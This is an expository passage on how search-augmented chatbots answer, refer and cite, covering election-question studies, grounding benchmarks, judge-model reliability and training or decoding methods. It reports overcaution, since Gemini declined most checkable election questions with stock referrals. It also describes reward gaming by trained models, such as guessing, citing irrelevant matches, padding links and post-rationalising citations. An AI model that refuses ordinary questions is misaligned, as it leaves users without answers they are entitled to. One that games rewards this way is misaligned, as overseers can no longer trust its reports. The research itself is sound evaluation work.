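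The closest figures come from Joren and colleagues. When the text provided was sufficient to answer the question, the five models declined 1.6% to 11.1% of the time. Every model except Claude declined less often than it answered wrongly. These figures cover only 63 questions and count only outright abstention, so they don't show how often chatbots answer and still send the user elsewhere.

### Election questions

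Voting is a hard case because the user often needs a referral. Rules differ between places and change between elections, a mistake can make someone lose their vote, and the office that sets a deadline usually publishes it.

Google responded in 2024 by restricting what its Gemini chatbot could answer about elections in several countries. In the two weeks before that year's British general election, researchers put 100 questions to Gemini, ChatGPT-4o and Perplexity. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* reports that Gemini answered ten of them. For the other 90 it gave one of three stock replies, each suggesting that the user try Google Search. The questions had checkable answers, and some were as simple as how many seats the House of Commons has. The referral was also poor because it sent users to a search engine instead of the body that runs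 elections, so they had to start again.

Declining did avoid some errors. ChatGPT answered 78% of the questions correctly and Perplexity 83%, but ChatGPT listed Humza Yousaf as the leader of the Scottish National Party weeks after he had resigned, and Perplexity named only one candidate correctly when asked who was standing in one Welsh constituency. Even if all of ChatGPT's other 22 replies counted as wrong, though some were partly right, answering would beat declining unless a wrong answer did about three and a half times as much harm as a right one did good (78 ÷ 22). A wrong polling date could easily do that much harm, but a wrong number of seats in the Commons could not, and a rule that covers a whole topic treats both questions the same way.

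States United, an American elections nonprofit, later tested how often ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews point voters to official sources (*AI and Elections*, 2026). In the first round, in autumn 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a factual error. In the second, in January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors. The second round used more types of question but covered only three states instead of six, so better models may not fully explain the drop.

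The organisation regards one measure as more important than any other, namely whether the response mentions the state's official election website. ChatGPT did so in 39.4% of its responses and Google in 55.6% of its written summaries. The type of question made a big difference:

| Question | ChatGPT named the state site | Google named the state site |
|---|---|---|
| Where is my closest polling location? | 88.2% | 100% |
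| All other questions | 33.6% | 50% |

The polling place depends on the voter's address, which the chatbot doesn't have, so it can do little except refer the voter elsewhere. For the other questions, the low figures are harder to judge. States United counts it as a failure when a chatbot explains how to register but doesn't name the site where the voter can do so, and that seems right. But the same measure also counts against a reply that gives only the correct date of the general election. So even if every reply were ideal, the share that named the state site might be well below 100%.

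During the test, Google began replacing many of its election summaries with lists of links, although it had been writing summaries for the same kinds of question a few days earlier. A typical summary had about 225 words, while the new responses had nine words and an average of 9.6 links. States United recorded that none of the new responses named a state election site. They included links to state government pages, about 1.6 per response in private browsing, but nothing marked those as the ones to trust. When the researchers asked Google's AI about the change, its response mentioned both accuracy and making money from AI search, which is weak evidence of Google's actual reasons.

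*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation, used harder questions. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models with search about voting in ten states, many of which had recently changed their rules. Each model got 15 ordinary questions per state, in English and in Spanish. In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best with 89% accurate and complete, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst with 61%. In Spanish, only 55% of responses were accurate and complete, mostly because the models left out more of what voters needed.

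Many errors came from rules that had changed. In 2026, Arizona voters whose signature didn't match the one on file had five calendar days after Election Day to fix the problem. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit of five business days in at least one language. Someone who relied on that answer could miss the deadline even if it linked to an official page. Official sites can add to the problem by keeping outdated pages and documents that search tools still find, and de la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to remove them.

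To get the top mark in their scoring, a response had to be current, accurate and complete for the question asked. If it also raised exceptions of its own, it had to point the voter to the official source for any details they would need. A referral could therefore cover a side issue but not replace the main answer. This rule is sensible because it lets a chatbot keep a reply short while still telling the voter where to find the details.

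The researchers also asked leading questions about supposed fraud, such as whether hackers can get into voting machines. The models usually rejected the false claims, but they differed in how often they added a reliable source. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 did so more than 90% of the time, and Muse Spark only about 40%. Adding a source is useful even when the answer is right, because someone who suspects a cover-up has little reason to trust a chatbot's answer alone.

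The day before the midterm elections in November, NPR published *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), which reports the results of another test. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and found that 14% of October's answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

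The 14% is close to the 12% from June and far from the zero that States United found. Differences in the questions probably explain much of that gap. A chatbot that finds the date of a primary may still fail to explain correctly what happens to a ballot with a mismatched signature, because the rule is conditional and old versions of it are common online.

### When to refer

A chatbot should refer the user elsewhere instead of answering when the answer depends on something it can't see, such as a voter's address or registration status, or when searches have failed and a wrong answer would be harmful. It should link to the page where the user can finish the task. Isabel Linzer, an elections analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, similarly told a reporter for CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that in high-stakes situations, chatbots should connect people directly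 to the most important sources, such as the site where they can register.

When the chatbot has found an answer but the rule is conditional or has changed recently, it should give the answer and tell the user what to check and where. "You have five calendar days after Election Day to fix your signature; your county's election office can confirm that it has received the correction" is more useful than a general warning that rules may vary. Claude's app shows a standing banner on election questions that links to a nonpartisan voter information service. States United recommends this design because the banner appears even when the generated text omits a referral. But the banner can't help a voter who reads a wrong deadline and never clicks the link, so a chatbot that is unsure of a deadline should leave it out and give the link.

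When the chatbot has found a fact that doesn't depend on the user's circumstances, the citation is enough. It can give the date of a general election or the library's closing time on an ordinary Saturday without further advice. If every reply ends with "check the official website", users will learn to skip that advice even when they need it, such as on Christmas Eve, when the timetable has a gap.

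## Scoring an answer for support and for relevance

An answer can be unsupported, incomplete or padded, and a measure that lowers the score for one of these faults can raise it for another. Benchmarks therefore combine several measures, most of which rely on a judge model.

### From claims to a score

In most methods for scoring support, a person or a judge model splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence relevant to each one, and decides whether the evidence supports it. A formula then combines the decisions into one score.

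Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, give their judge models a worked example. The source text states that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits. In the four-sentence reply, "Apples are red" is supported, and the judge has to quote the words that prove it. "Bananas are green" contradicts the source. "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported, because the source doesn't mention prices. "Enjoy your fruit!" needs no evidence. A commercial checking service, described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, likewise skips sentences such as "Here is what I found."

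A judge model catches many more ungrounded replies when it checks them sentence by sentence. Jacovi and colleagues tested several prompts on 402 replies that people had already labelled. When GPT-4o judged each reply as a whole, it passed 94% of the ungrounded replies and failed 1% of the grounded ones. When it had to label every sentence and copy out the evidence, it passed 32% of the ungrounded replies but failed 17% of the grounded ones.

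The simplest way to combine the decisions comes from Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, which introduced a set of measures now known as RAGAS. They call this one faithfulness:

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

If the greeting isn't counted, the fruit reply scores 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. Other benchmarks fail an answer if even one claim lacks support. An answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 scores 95% under the first rule and zero under the second.

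### FACTS Grounding

If answers are scored only for support, a model can score well by saying very little. Suppose a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The company's annual report would support that answer, but the user still wouldn't know why revenue fell.

Jacovi and colleagues designed their benchmark, FACTS Grounding, to reject such replies. It has 1,719 human-written requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from that document. One request is to summarise a study of pregnancy after the age of 40. Judge models disqualify any reply that doesn't properly address the request. Any other reply passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The final score is the percentage of replies that pass, averaged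 over the judges.

In the first version, disqualification lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. A reply was disqualified only if all three judges agreed, so the rule removed only the worst evasions.

The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, comes from Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It keeps the same requests but uses newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. These are some of the published scores, which have margins of error of about two to three points:

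| Model | FACTS Grounding v2 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro here, although it scored much higher on the same team's test of web search (83.8% against 63.9%). Finding facts and keeping to a given document seem to be partly separate skills. All these models are now at least a year old. The scores can't be compared with those from the first version of the test because the judges changed.

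FACTS Grounding does not directly penalize padding. A reply that answers the request and then repeats half the document could pass, although each extra claim is another chance to fail.

### Vital and optional facts

To measure completeness, researchers need a list of what a good answer should contain. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests run by the US standards agency NIST, has made such lists since 2003 and calls the facts on them nuggets. A good answer must include the "vital" nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are worth having but optional.

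Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, automated much of this work. GPT-4o read the relevant passages for each question, built up a list of at most 30 nuggets and labelled each as vital or okay, and the software kept the top 20. GPT-4o then marked whether an answer contained each nugget fully, partly or not at all. For comparison, NIST's assessors edited lists of suggested nuggets, which took about an hour per question, and marked the answers themselves. The main score is

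completeness = vital nuggets fully present ÷ all vital nuggets

The two methods can give very different results. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, GPT-4o listed nine vital nuggets and found four of them in a sample answer, for a score of 44%. The assessor listed six and found only one, for 17%. Both lists included the fact that rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts. In the answer, rulers transported them "to the coast", which GPT-4o counted as a match and the assessor didn't. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), a fuller study, found that automatic scores agreed better with people's scores when the model only matched nuggets to answers and did not also write the list.

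Scoring only for completeness rewards long answers, because the formula ignores everything in an answer that isn't a vital nugget, including false statements. Pradeep and colleagues found that longer answers generally scored higher, and only the track's 400-word limit restricted their length.

TREC therefore scores support separately. In the 2025 round, which Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, assessors compared each sentence with the first passage it cited. A sentence earned 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support or no citation. The average over all sentences is a form of citation recall.

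The system with the best support score, 0.84, had the worst completeness score, 0.06, among those that people scored for completeness. Its name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it assembled its answers without a language model, perhaps by copying sentences. The most complete system scored 0.39 for completeness but only 0.36 for support. None of the five systems that included more than 30% of the vital nuggets scored above 0.42 for support. These gaps are large, but small differences between systems mean little because the assessors used 22 questions for completeness and 17 for support.

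A related test by Cheng and colleagues, about images, requires both qualities, so an answer must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. One model described a mural and included all four essential facts, but added that the artist's signature was in white text. The signature was black, so the whole answer failed over a detail the model could have left out.

### Answer relevance in RAGAS

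RAGAS measures relevance by working backwards from the answer. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. Another network turns these and the user's question into vectors, and the score is

answer relevance = average similarity between the user's question and the generated questions

A reply about the library's mill owner and maps might lead the model to write "What is the history of Alder Road Library?", which is not very similar to a question about closing time. But the formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true. "It closes at 4 pm today" and "It closes at 5 pm today" answer the same question, so they should score about the same.

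Es and colleagues tested their measures on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, people chose the better of two answers, and the researchers counted how often the measure gave that answer the higher score. It did so 95% of the time for faithfulness and 78% for answer relevance, where guessing would give 50%. The faithfulness test was fairly easy, because one answer came from the page and the other from a model that hadn't seen it. In the relevance test, the worse answer was deliberately incomplete, so the experiment didn't show whether the relevance measure detects padding, which it was also meant to do.

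They also scored the retrieved text by the share of its sentences that help to answer the question, a measure that matched human judgments 70% of the time. Developers still use scores derived from these. *ragR* (2026), a software package, combines faithfulness and answer relevance with two measures of retrieval, so that a developer can tell whether the search failed or the chatbot answered badly from good results.

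### Scoring the four library replies

For the question of when Alder Road Library closes today, the list of vital facts has one entry, which is 4 pm. Excess here is the number of statements and pieces of advice that the user doesn't need. (YapScore would count extra characters instead.)

| Reply | Support | Completeness | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes at 4 pm today | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 |
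| Closes at 5 pm today | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0 |
| 4 pm, plus history, maps and advice | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 6 |
| Hours can vary, check the website | 1 of 1 (100%) | 0 of 1 (0%) | 2 |

The padded reply makes five claims: the closing time, the opening year, the mill owner's money, the map collection and the busy Saturdays. Only the closing time is in the search results. The other four claims count as excess, along with the advice to arrive early and to bring a library card. In the last reply, "Opening hours can vary" passes the support test because the council's page gives different hours for different days.

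The needless referral gets full marks when answers are scored only for support, and the padded reply does when they are scored only for completeness. Scoring only for excess ranks the stale answer equal to the correct one. Averaging support and completeness gives the padded reply 60% and the referral 50%, which is too high for both. The FACTS method works better here because it passes only the correct answer. It disqualifies the referral and fails the stale and padded replies for unsupported claims. But if the council's page had included the history, the maps and the busy Saturdays, the padded reply would also pass, and only the excess count would reveal the problem.

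The list of facts can also encourage padding. Suppose it included the weekday hours and the Sunday closure as okay nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues report a secondary score that gives an okay nugget half the weight of a vital one. The one-line reply would score 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 50%, and a reply that recited the whole timetable would score 100%. That makes sense for the broad questions in TREC, but not for a question about closing time.

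If the hours had never changed, all three measures would give the "5 pm" reply full marks, even though it came from memory.

### Telling evidence from memory

One way to check whether a model could have answered from memory is to ask the same question with search turned off. If the model still gets it right, the question can't show whether search helped. For their search test, Cheng and colleagues dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Other models may be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory, so each model needs its own test without search.

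Another way to test whether a model uses a document is to alter the document, as *ClashEval* does. If a test copy of the council's page gives 3 pm instead of 5 pm, a model that still answers 5 pm is relying on memory.

Researchers can use genuine documents if the facts in them are newer than the training data, since the model can't have memorised the answer. Es and colleagues chose Wikipedia pages about events from 2022 onwards for this reason. But any model released today has probably been trained on text about 2022, so researchers have to keep finding new facts, as Walters and colleagues did with changes from 2026.

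FACTS Grounding lacks these controls. Its documents come from the web, so models may have seen them in training. Jacovi and colleagues respond that the requests are new and that all leading models have trained on web text. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but a claim still counts as grounded if the model remembered it from training and the document happens to support it.

For their search test, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions whose answers people thought unlikely to change within five years. This keeps the answer key correct, but it excludes the facts most likely to produce stale answers. In March 2026, Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter on AI benchmarks, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the test with 85.56%. That score is weak evidence of how the model would handle a question about a library that has changed its hours.

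### How far to trust a judge model

Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with people on 320 replies, of which people considered 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Judge | Ungrounded replies caught | Grounded replies wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |

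GPT-5 judged 72% of the replies correctly and Gemini 76%. A judge that passed every reply would have been right 79% of the time without catching any errors, so the researchers chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded replies. On this sample, the two judges together would have rated 70% of replies as grounded, while people rated 79% as grounded, so the published FACTS scores may also be too low.

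Other judges are too lenient. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, had GPT-4o and NIST's assessors label whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence citing it. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o found no support in 18% of the pairs and the assessors in 35%. For another set of pairs, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Seeing the labels may have helped the assessors avoid careless mistakes, or it may have swayed them.

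People's labels aren't a perfect standard either. Another person re-examined 537 of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. GPT-4o had confused similar terms, such as police and security specialists, and had sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence. It also tended to give partial credit when a passage was only on the same theme. The assessors had missed facts in the middle of passages, and one marked a sentence about Taylor Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported by a passage that didn't support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew rather than on the passage.

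Adding a second judge model is of limited help because models may share the same errors. On the disputed pairs, Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors. Models also tend to rate their own replies higher, by about 3% on average in the first version of FACTS Grounding. The two judges in the current version come from Google and OpenAI, whose models took the top four places. A 3% bias could change the order of models with close scores, but it wouldn't explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored seven points below Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's o3 did badly despite the OpenAI judge.

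Judge models are more reliable for ranking systems than for checking single answers, because many of their errors cancel out over a large set of questions. Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human completeness scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.78 for whole systems, which means the two methods put about 89% of pairs of systems in the same order, ignoring ties. For individual answers it was 0.32, or about 66% of pairs, when 50% would be expected by chance.

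## Methods that correct these failures

Developers can change a model's instructions, its training, the way it picks each word, or the software around it. Researchers have mostly tested methods that target one failure, and several of these make another worse.

### Instructions to use the sources or to be brief

Instructions are easy to change, but their effects are hard to predict. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected questions from six public datasets where Llama-3-8B's memory contradicted an accurate passage, then gave the model the passage. With an ordinary prompt, its answers matched the passage about 63% of the time and its memory 11% of the time. Another prompt presented the passage as someone's opinion and told the model to answer from it. Answers from memory fell to 8%, but answers that matched the passage also fell, to 56%, so the model relied less on its memory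 without getting better at finding the answer in the passage.

In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of prompt on passages altered to contain false facts. The share of answers that followed the passage rose from 24% to 58% for Qwen2-7B but fell from 36% to 33% for Llama-3-8B. Yet Huang and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on the same benchmark and found that the prompt raised its score from 26% to 66%. Small differences in wording or scoring evidently change the results a great deal, so a developer can't assume that a prompt from a published study will work in a different product.

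*When Context Misleads* reports that instructions to tell the truth did not alone stop models from repeating errors in documents. Procedures in which the model compared its own answer with the document's recovered more correct answers, but some substantially reduced accuracy when the document was sound.

There is less evidence on how to keep answers brief. In Zhang, Das and Zhang's test, GPT-4o was often wordy even though its instructions asked for a single phrase, so an instruction isn't enough by itself. Nobody seems to have published a proper test, which would ask the same search-augmented chatbot the same questions with and without the instruction, and count both the padding and the necessary facts left out.

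### Training on altered documents

When training documents agree with what a model remembers, it can answer without learning to read them, so researchers alter the documents, much as they do in tests of knowledge conflicts. In the procedure from *COFFEQA* (2026), a language model receives a question, a passage and a new target answer, then rewrites the passage to support that answer, changing as little else as possible. Training on these passages rewards the model being trained only when it uses the passage to answer.

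Bi and colleagues built pairs of responses this way. In one passage, the English footballer Bobby Moore was an American and the president of the United States was Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician. The question was who heads the country where Moore holds citizenship. The "faithful" response reasoned from the passage to Komšić, and the "stubborn" one reasoned from the real facts to Charles III. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, it reduces

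loss = −log σ(β × [G(faithful) − G(stubborn)])

Here *G* is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when training began, β is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*), the same function that converted WebGPT's scores into preferences. The loss falls as the faithful response becomes more probable relative to the stubborn one.

On questions with a single altered fact, this raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 24% to 74% for Qwen2-7B, from 36% to 70% for Llama-3-8B, and from 62% to 92% for Llama-2-7B. Training on the faithful responses alone added less than two points, so the models apparently also needed examples of answers to avoid.

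These tests count every answer that follows the document as a success, including the answer "Komšić". A model trained this way should get better at adopting a library's new hours, but also at repeating a spam page. Bi and colleagues found no drop in performance on TruthfulQA, but that test contains no misleading documents. When Li and colleagues trained a model on true and false statements together, it resisted more of the errors but also accepted fewer valid corrections.

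Ordinary training can also make models less faithful to their sources. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines summaries of texts that conflict with what the model has learned to say. Removing the safety examples from one open model's training made its summaries more faithful overall but the model considerably less safe. A narrower correction was to keep the earlier training and rerun only the preference stage, using 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of such a text.

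### Rewards for searching and citing

The simplest reinforcement learning for search rewards a model when its final answer is right. A model can then earn full reward by guessing, or by checking one clue in a question and ignoring the rest. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, added a reward for evidence. Their questions describe something through a chain of clues, and a judge model splits each question into about ten facts. A fact earns credit if the reply names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported facts link it to the final answer. The reward for each attempt is

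reward = (1 − α) × *C* + α × *C* × *E*

where *C* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *E* is the attempt's share of credited facts divided by the best share among several attempts at the question. With α at 0.3, a right answer with half the evidence of the best attempt earns 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing, however well the model cites it.

On questions that every version of a 30-billion-parameter model could finish, the cited pages supported an average of 6.2 facts before reinforcement learning, 5.3 after training that rewarded only right answers, and 6.6 after training with the evidence reward. Accuracy on BrowseComp, a hard test of web search, was 20.5%, 18.9% and 24.8%, respectively. The usual reward, for right answers alone, therefore made the model worse at citing and slightly worse at answering when it had plenty of room to search.

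Much of the design prevents cheating. The judge considers at most 20 cited pages, so the model can't earn credit by citing everything. Without the rule that facts must link to the answer, a smaller model learned to find people and things that matched single clues but had nothing to do with the question, and its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Rewarding citations in wrong answers as well as right ones lowered it to 13.3%. Even with the rules in place, raising α to 0.5 cut the smaller model's accuracy on another test from 50.2% to 42.4%, because collecting evidence competed with finding the answer.

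A citation reward also depends on how the judge defines support. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge's instructions allow it to label a statement "fully supported" when the source backs most of the information in it. A model trained on that label could add an invented detail to an otherwise supported sentence without losing any reward.

Several citations may repeat one source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 replies from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's test for correct answers. In 85 of them (33%), the apparent agreement came from several pages that traced back to the same original. The researchers' reward applies up to six checks to each reply, including whether it cites at least two sources, whether they are independent, and whether it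 handles disagreements properly. The score is the number of the first check the reply fails, or 7 if it passes them all. After training on this reward, a small model's average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, according to a judge from a different company.

This reward suits contested questions, but some questions need only one source. The answer "Alder Road Library closes at 4 pm today", with a link to the official timetable on the council's page, has enough evidence, yet it fails the second check and scores 2 out of 7. Applied to every question, the reward would teach a chatbot to pad its answers with links. It also doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

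### Training a model to report what it used

A model can earn most of these rewards with post-rationalised citations. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) addresses this by giving extra reward to steps that depend on retrieved evidence. To find them, the method scores the model's steps again with the evidence hidden, which adds computation to training.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, instead trained models to tell the user what had changed the answer. They gave a model a question with added information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, that pointed to a particular answer. If the model gave that answer, they removed the information and asked four more times. They concluded that the information had influenced the model if it repeated the answer at most once, and that the model would have given the answer anyway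 if it repeated it at least three times. They then rewrote only the last line of each response to name the influential source or state that there was none, and trained the model on the rewritten responses.

Each model's score was its balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential information that the model credits and the share of uninfluential information that it leaves uncredited. Crediting everything, crediting nothing and guessing at random all score 0.50. Eleven leading models scored 0.50 to 0.66 when the added information was a user's suggestion. GPT-5 mini, for instance, credited 71% of the suggestions that had changed its answer and 65% of those that hadn't. After training, four small open models scored 0.85 to 0.90. Training worked far better than telling models to name a source only if their answer would change without it.

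The training has to cover each kind of source. Models that learned from users' suggestions alone got worse at crediting other information. Even after training on four kinds, one model was wrong in 339 of 2,121 cases (16%), mostly because it failed to distinguish agreeing with a source from relying on it. The new line also can't replace a citation. If a chatbot already knew that the library closes at 4 pm, it would correctly report that it hadn't relied on the council's page, but the user would still want the link.

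### Rewards and length

Reward models tend to favour long replies, and the simplest correction is to deduct points for length:

corrected reward = reward − *c* × length

In the earlier example, an extra paragraph raised a reply's score by 0.3. Setting *c* at 0.3 per paragraph removes that advantage. But the deduction is the same whether the paragraph covers the mill owner or warns that last entry is at 3:30, so a large *c* will also discourage useful additions.

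Developers can also remove the bias from the training pairs. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a model write eight responses to each prompt and chose the two that differed most in factual accuracy, provided that their lengths differed by less than 10%. Length then couldn't explain much of the preference. In one comparison of long answers, training on these pairs reduced the share of false claims from 76.2% to 66.9%. They didn't train a version on pairs with unmatched lengths, so it is unknown how much the matching contributed.

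The researchers used those pairs as a baseline for their own method, which has an all-or-nothing reward. A judge model compares each response with web pages on the topic and scores the response 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise. In the same comparison, this reward lowered the share of false claims to 45.8%, and a reward based on the percentage of correct claims lowered it to 51.7%. The percentage-based reward also reduced the quality of the model's ordinary replies by 22.8% on one benchmark, while the all-or-nothing reward reduced it by 1.4%.

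An all-or-nothing reward discourages padding without measuring length, because each added claim risks the whole reward. Chen and colleagues found that their models shortened answers mainly by dropping false claims, and kept nearly all the correct ones.

This reward has two gaps. The judge checks only for contradictions, so an invented map collection would pass if no page contradicted it. And "I don't know" always gets the full reward, as would "Please check the library's website". A separate penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour helps keep the model from falling back on such answers. The models also wrote their answers from memory, so the experiment doesn't show how the reward would affect a chatbot that searches.

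### ParamMute

Some researchers intervene directly in the network. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward network, a block of artificial neurons that seems to hold much of what the model has memorised. Huang and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 29 of Llama-3-8B, more of these neurons were active when the model's answer contradicted a passage than when the answer agreed with it.

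ParamMute picks the eight layers with the largest difference and turns them down:

block's output = λ × (neuron activity) × (stored values)

Setting λ to 1 leaves the model unchanged. Huang and colleagues set it to 0, which switches the eight blocks off completely. They then trained the altered model to answer from passages, adding a loss whenever the passage didn't raise the probability of the right answer enough.

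Across the six datasets, answers that matched the passage rose from 63.4% to 69.5%, and answers from memory fell from 10.9% to 6.2%. The additional training alone also reached 69.5%, with 7.0% of answers from memory, so the suppression reduced answers from memory by less than one further point. Switching off randomly chosen blocks worked less well, which supports the idea that the selected layers have a special role.

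The procedure weakens the model's ability to answer from memory. Without a passage, the right answers became far less probable after suppression, and after the full procedure their probability was too low to measure. The extra loss makes this almost inevitable, since a model can reduce that loss by making the right answer less likely when there is no passage. This might be acceptable in a tool that only answers from a company's documents, but a general chatbot answers many questions without searching and would need a second model for those.

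### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the model chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, use the question of how many football World Cups Argentina has won. The document lists three wins, in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model's memory predates the third, and it still answers "Two". The method runs the model once with the document and once without, then favours the words that the document made more likely:

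score(word) = *p*(word | question, document) × [*p*(word | question, document) ÷ *p*(word | question)]^α

Dividing each score by the total turns the scores back into probabilities. With invented probabilities and α = 1, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Without the document | With the document | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 90% | 60% | 0.6 × (0.6 ÷ 0.9) = 0.4 | 20% |
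| Three | 10% | 40% | 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.1) = 1.6 | 80% |

The document had made "Three" four times as likely, though not likely enough to win. The adjustment tips the balance.

On passages with swapped names, Shi and colleagues' method raised the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that followed the passage from 9.6% to 37.7%. On the original passages, it raised accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%. The method needs no training, but *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) notes that running the model twice doubles the computation. The method also requires the model's word probabilities, so people who use a closed model through its maker's service generally can't apply it.

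The formula has no way to tell a correct document from a false one. Replace "Two" and "Three" with "Paris" and "Lyon", and a page that wrongly calls Lyon the capital of France produces the same 80%. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested this by first finding out which facts each model knew. They also propose a correction that can lean either way:

score(word) = *p*(word | question)^(1 − τ) × *p*(word | question, document)^τ

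At τ = 1 the model behaves normally. Context-aware decoding always sets τ above 1, which pushes the answer away from memory. The new method, Adaptive Regime Routing, checks whether the model's favourite next word is more probable with the document than without it. If so, τ goes above 1, and if not, τ goes below 1 and memory regains some influence. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers:

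| Model and method | Memory wrong, document right | Memory right, document wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, adaptive | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, ordinary | 86.5 | 1.8 | 93.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, context-aware | 66.0 | 0.5 | 72.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, adaptive | 84.3 | 17.0 | 93.8 |

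Context-aware decoding, which is meant to correct for ignored documents, did badly even when the document was right, mainly because it distorted the length of answers. It made Llama-3-8B say more than was asked. When asked which country has the most pyramids, the model should have written "Sudan" and stopped. The document made continuing slightly more likely than stopping, strong versions of the adjustment magnified that difference, and the model copied a sentence about the number of pyramids. In Qwen2.5-7B the same mechanism cut answers short, so that "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander". The scoring accepted only exact answers, so it exaggerated the harm from run-on replies.

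The adaptive method is better, though it still fails on at least two-thirds of the false documents. It also lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 48.4% on one standard set of questions with sound documents. The method relies only on the model's confidence, which can be high even when the model is wrong.

### TrustMargin

Another approach is to write one answer from memory and one from the documents, then choose between them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, do this without any training, using how probable the model finds each answer. They calculate the average log-probability per token in three situations: given only the question (*Q*), given the question and the documents (*QD*), and given only the documents (*D*). The trust score adds two comparisons:

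prior margin = *Q*(document answer) − *Q*(memory answer)

binding margin = [*QD* − *D*](document answer) − [*QD* − *D*](memory answer)

trust score = prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin

The prior margin is negative when the model rates the document's answer as implausible. The binding margin measures how much the question adds to the documents' support for each answer, so a name gains nothing merely by appearing often in the text. The system uses the document's answer if the trust score is above −1.5.

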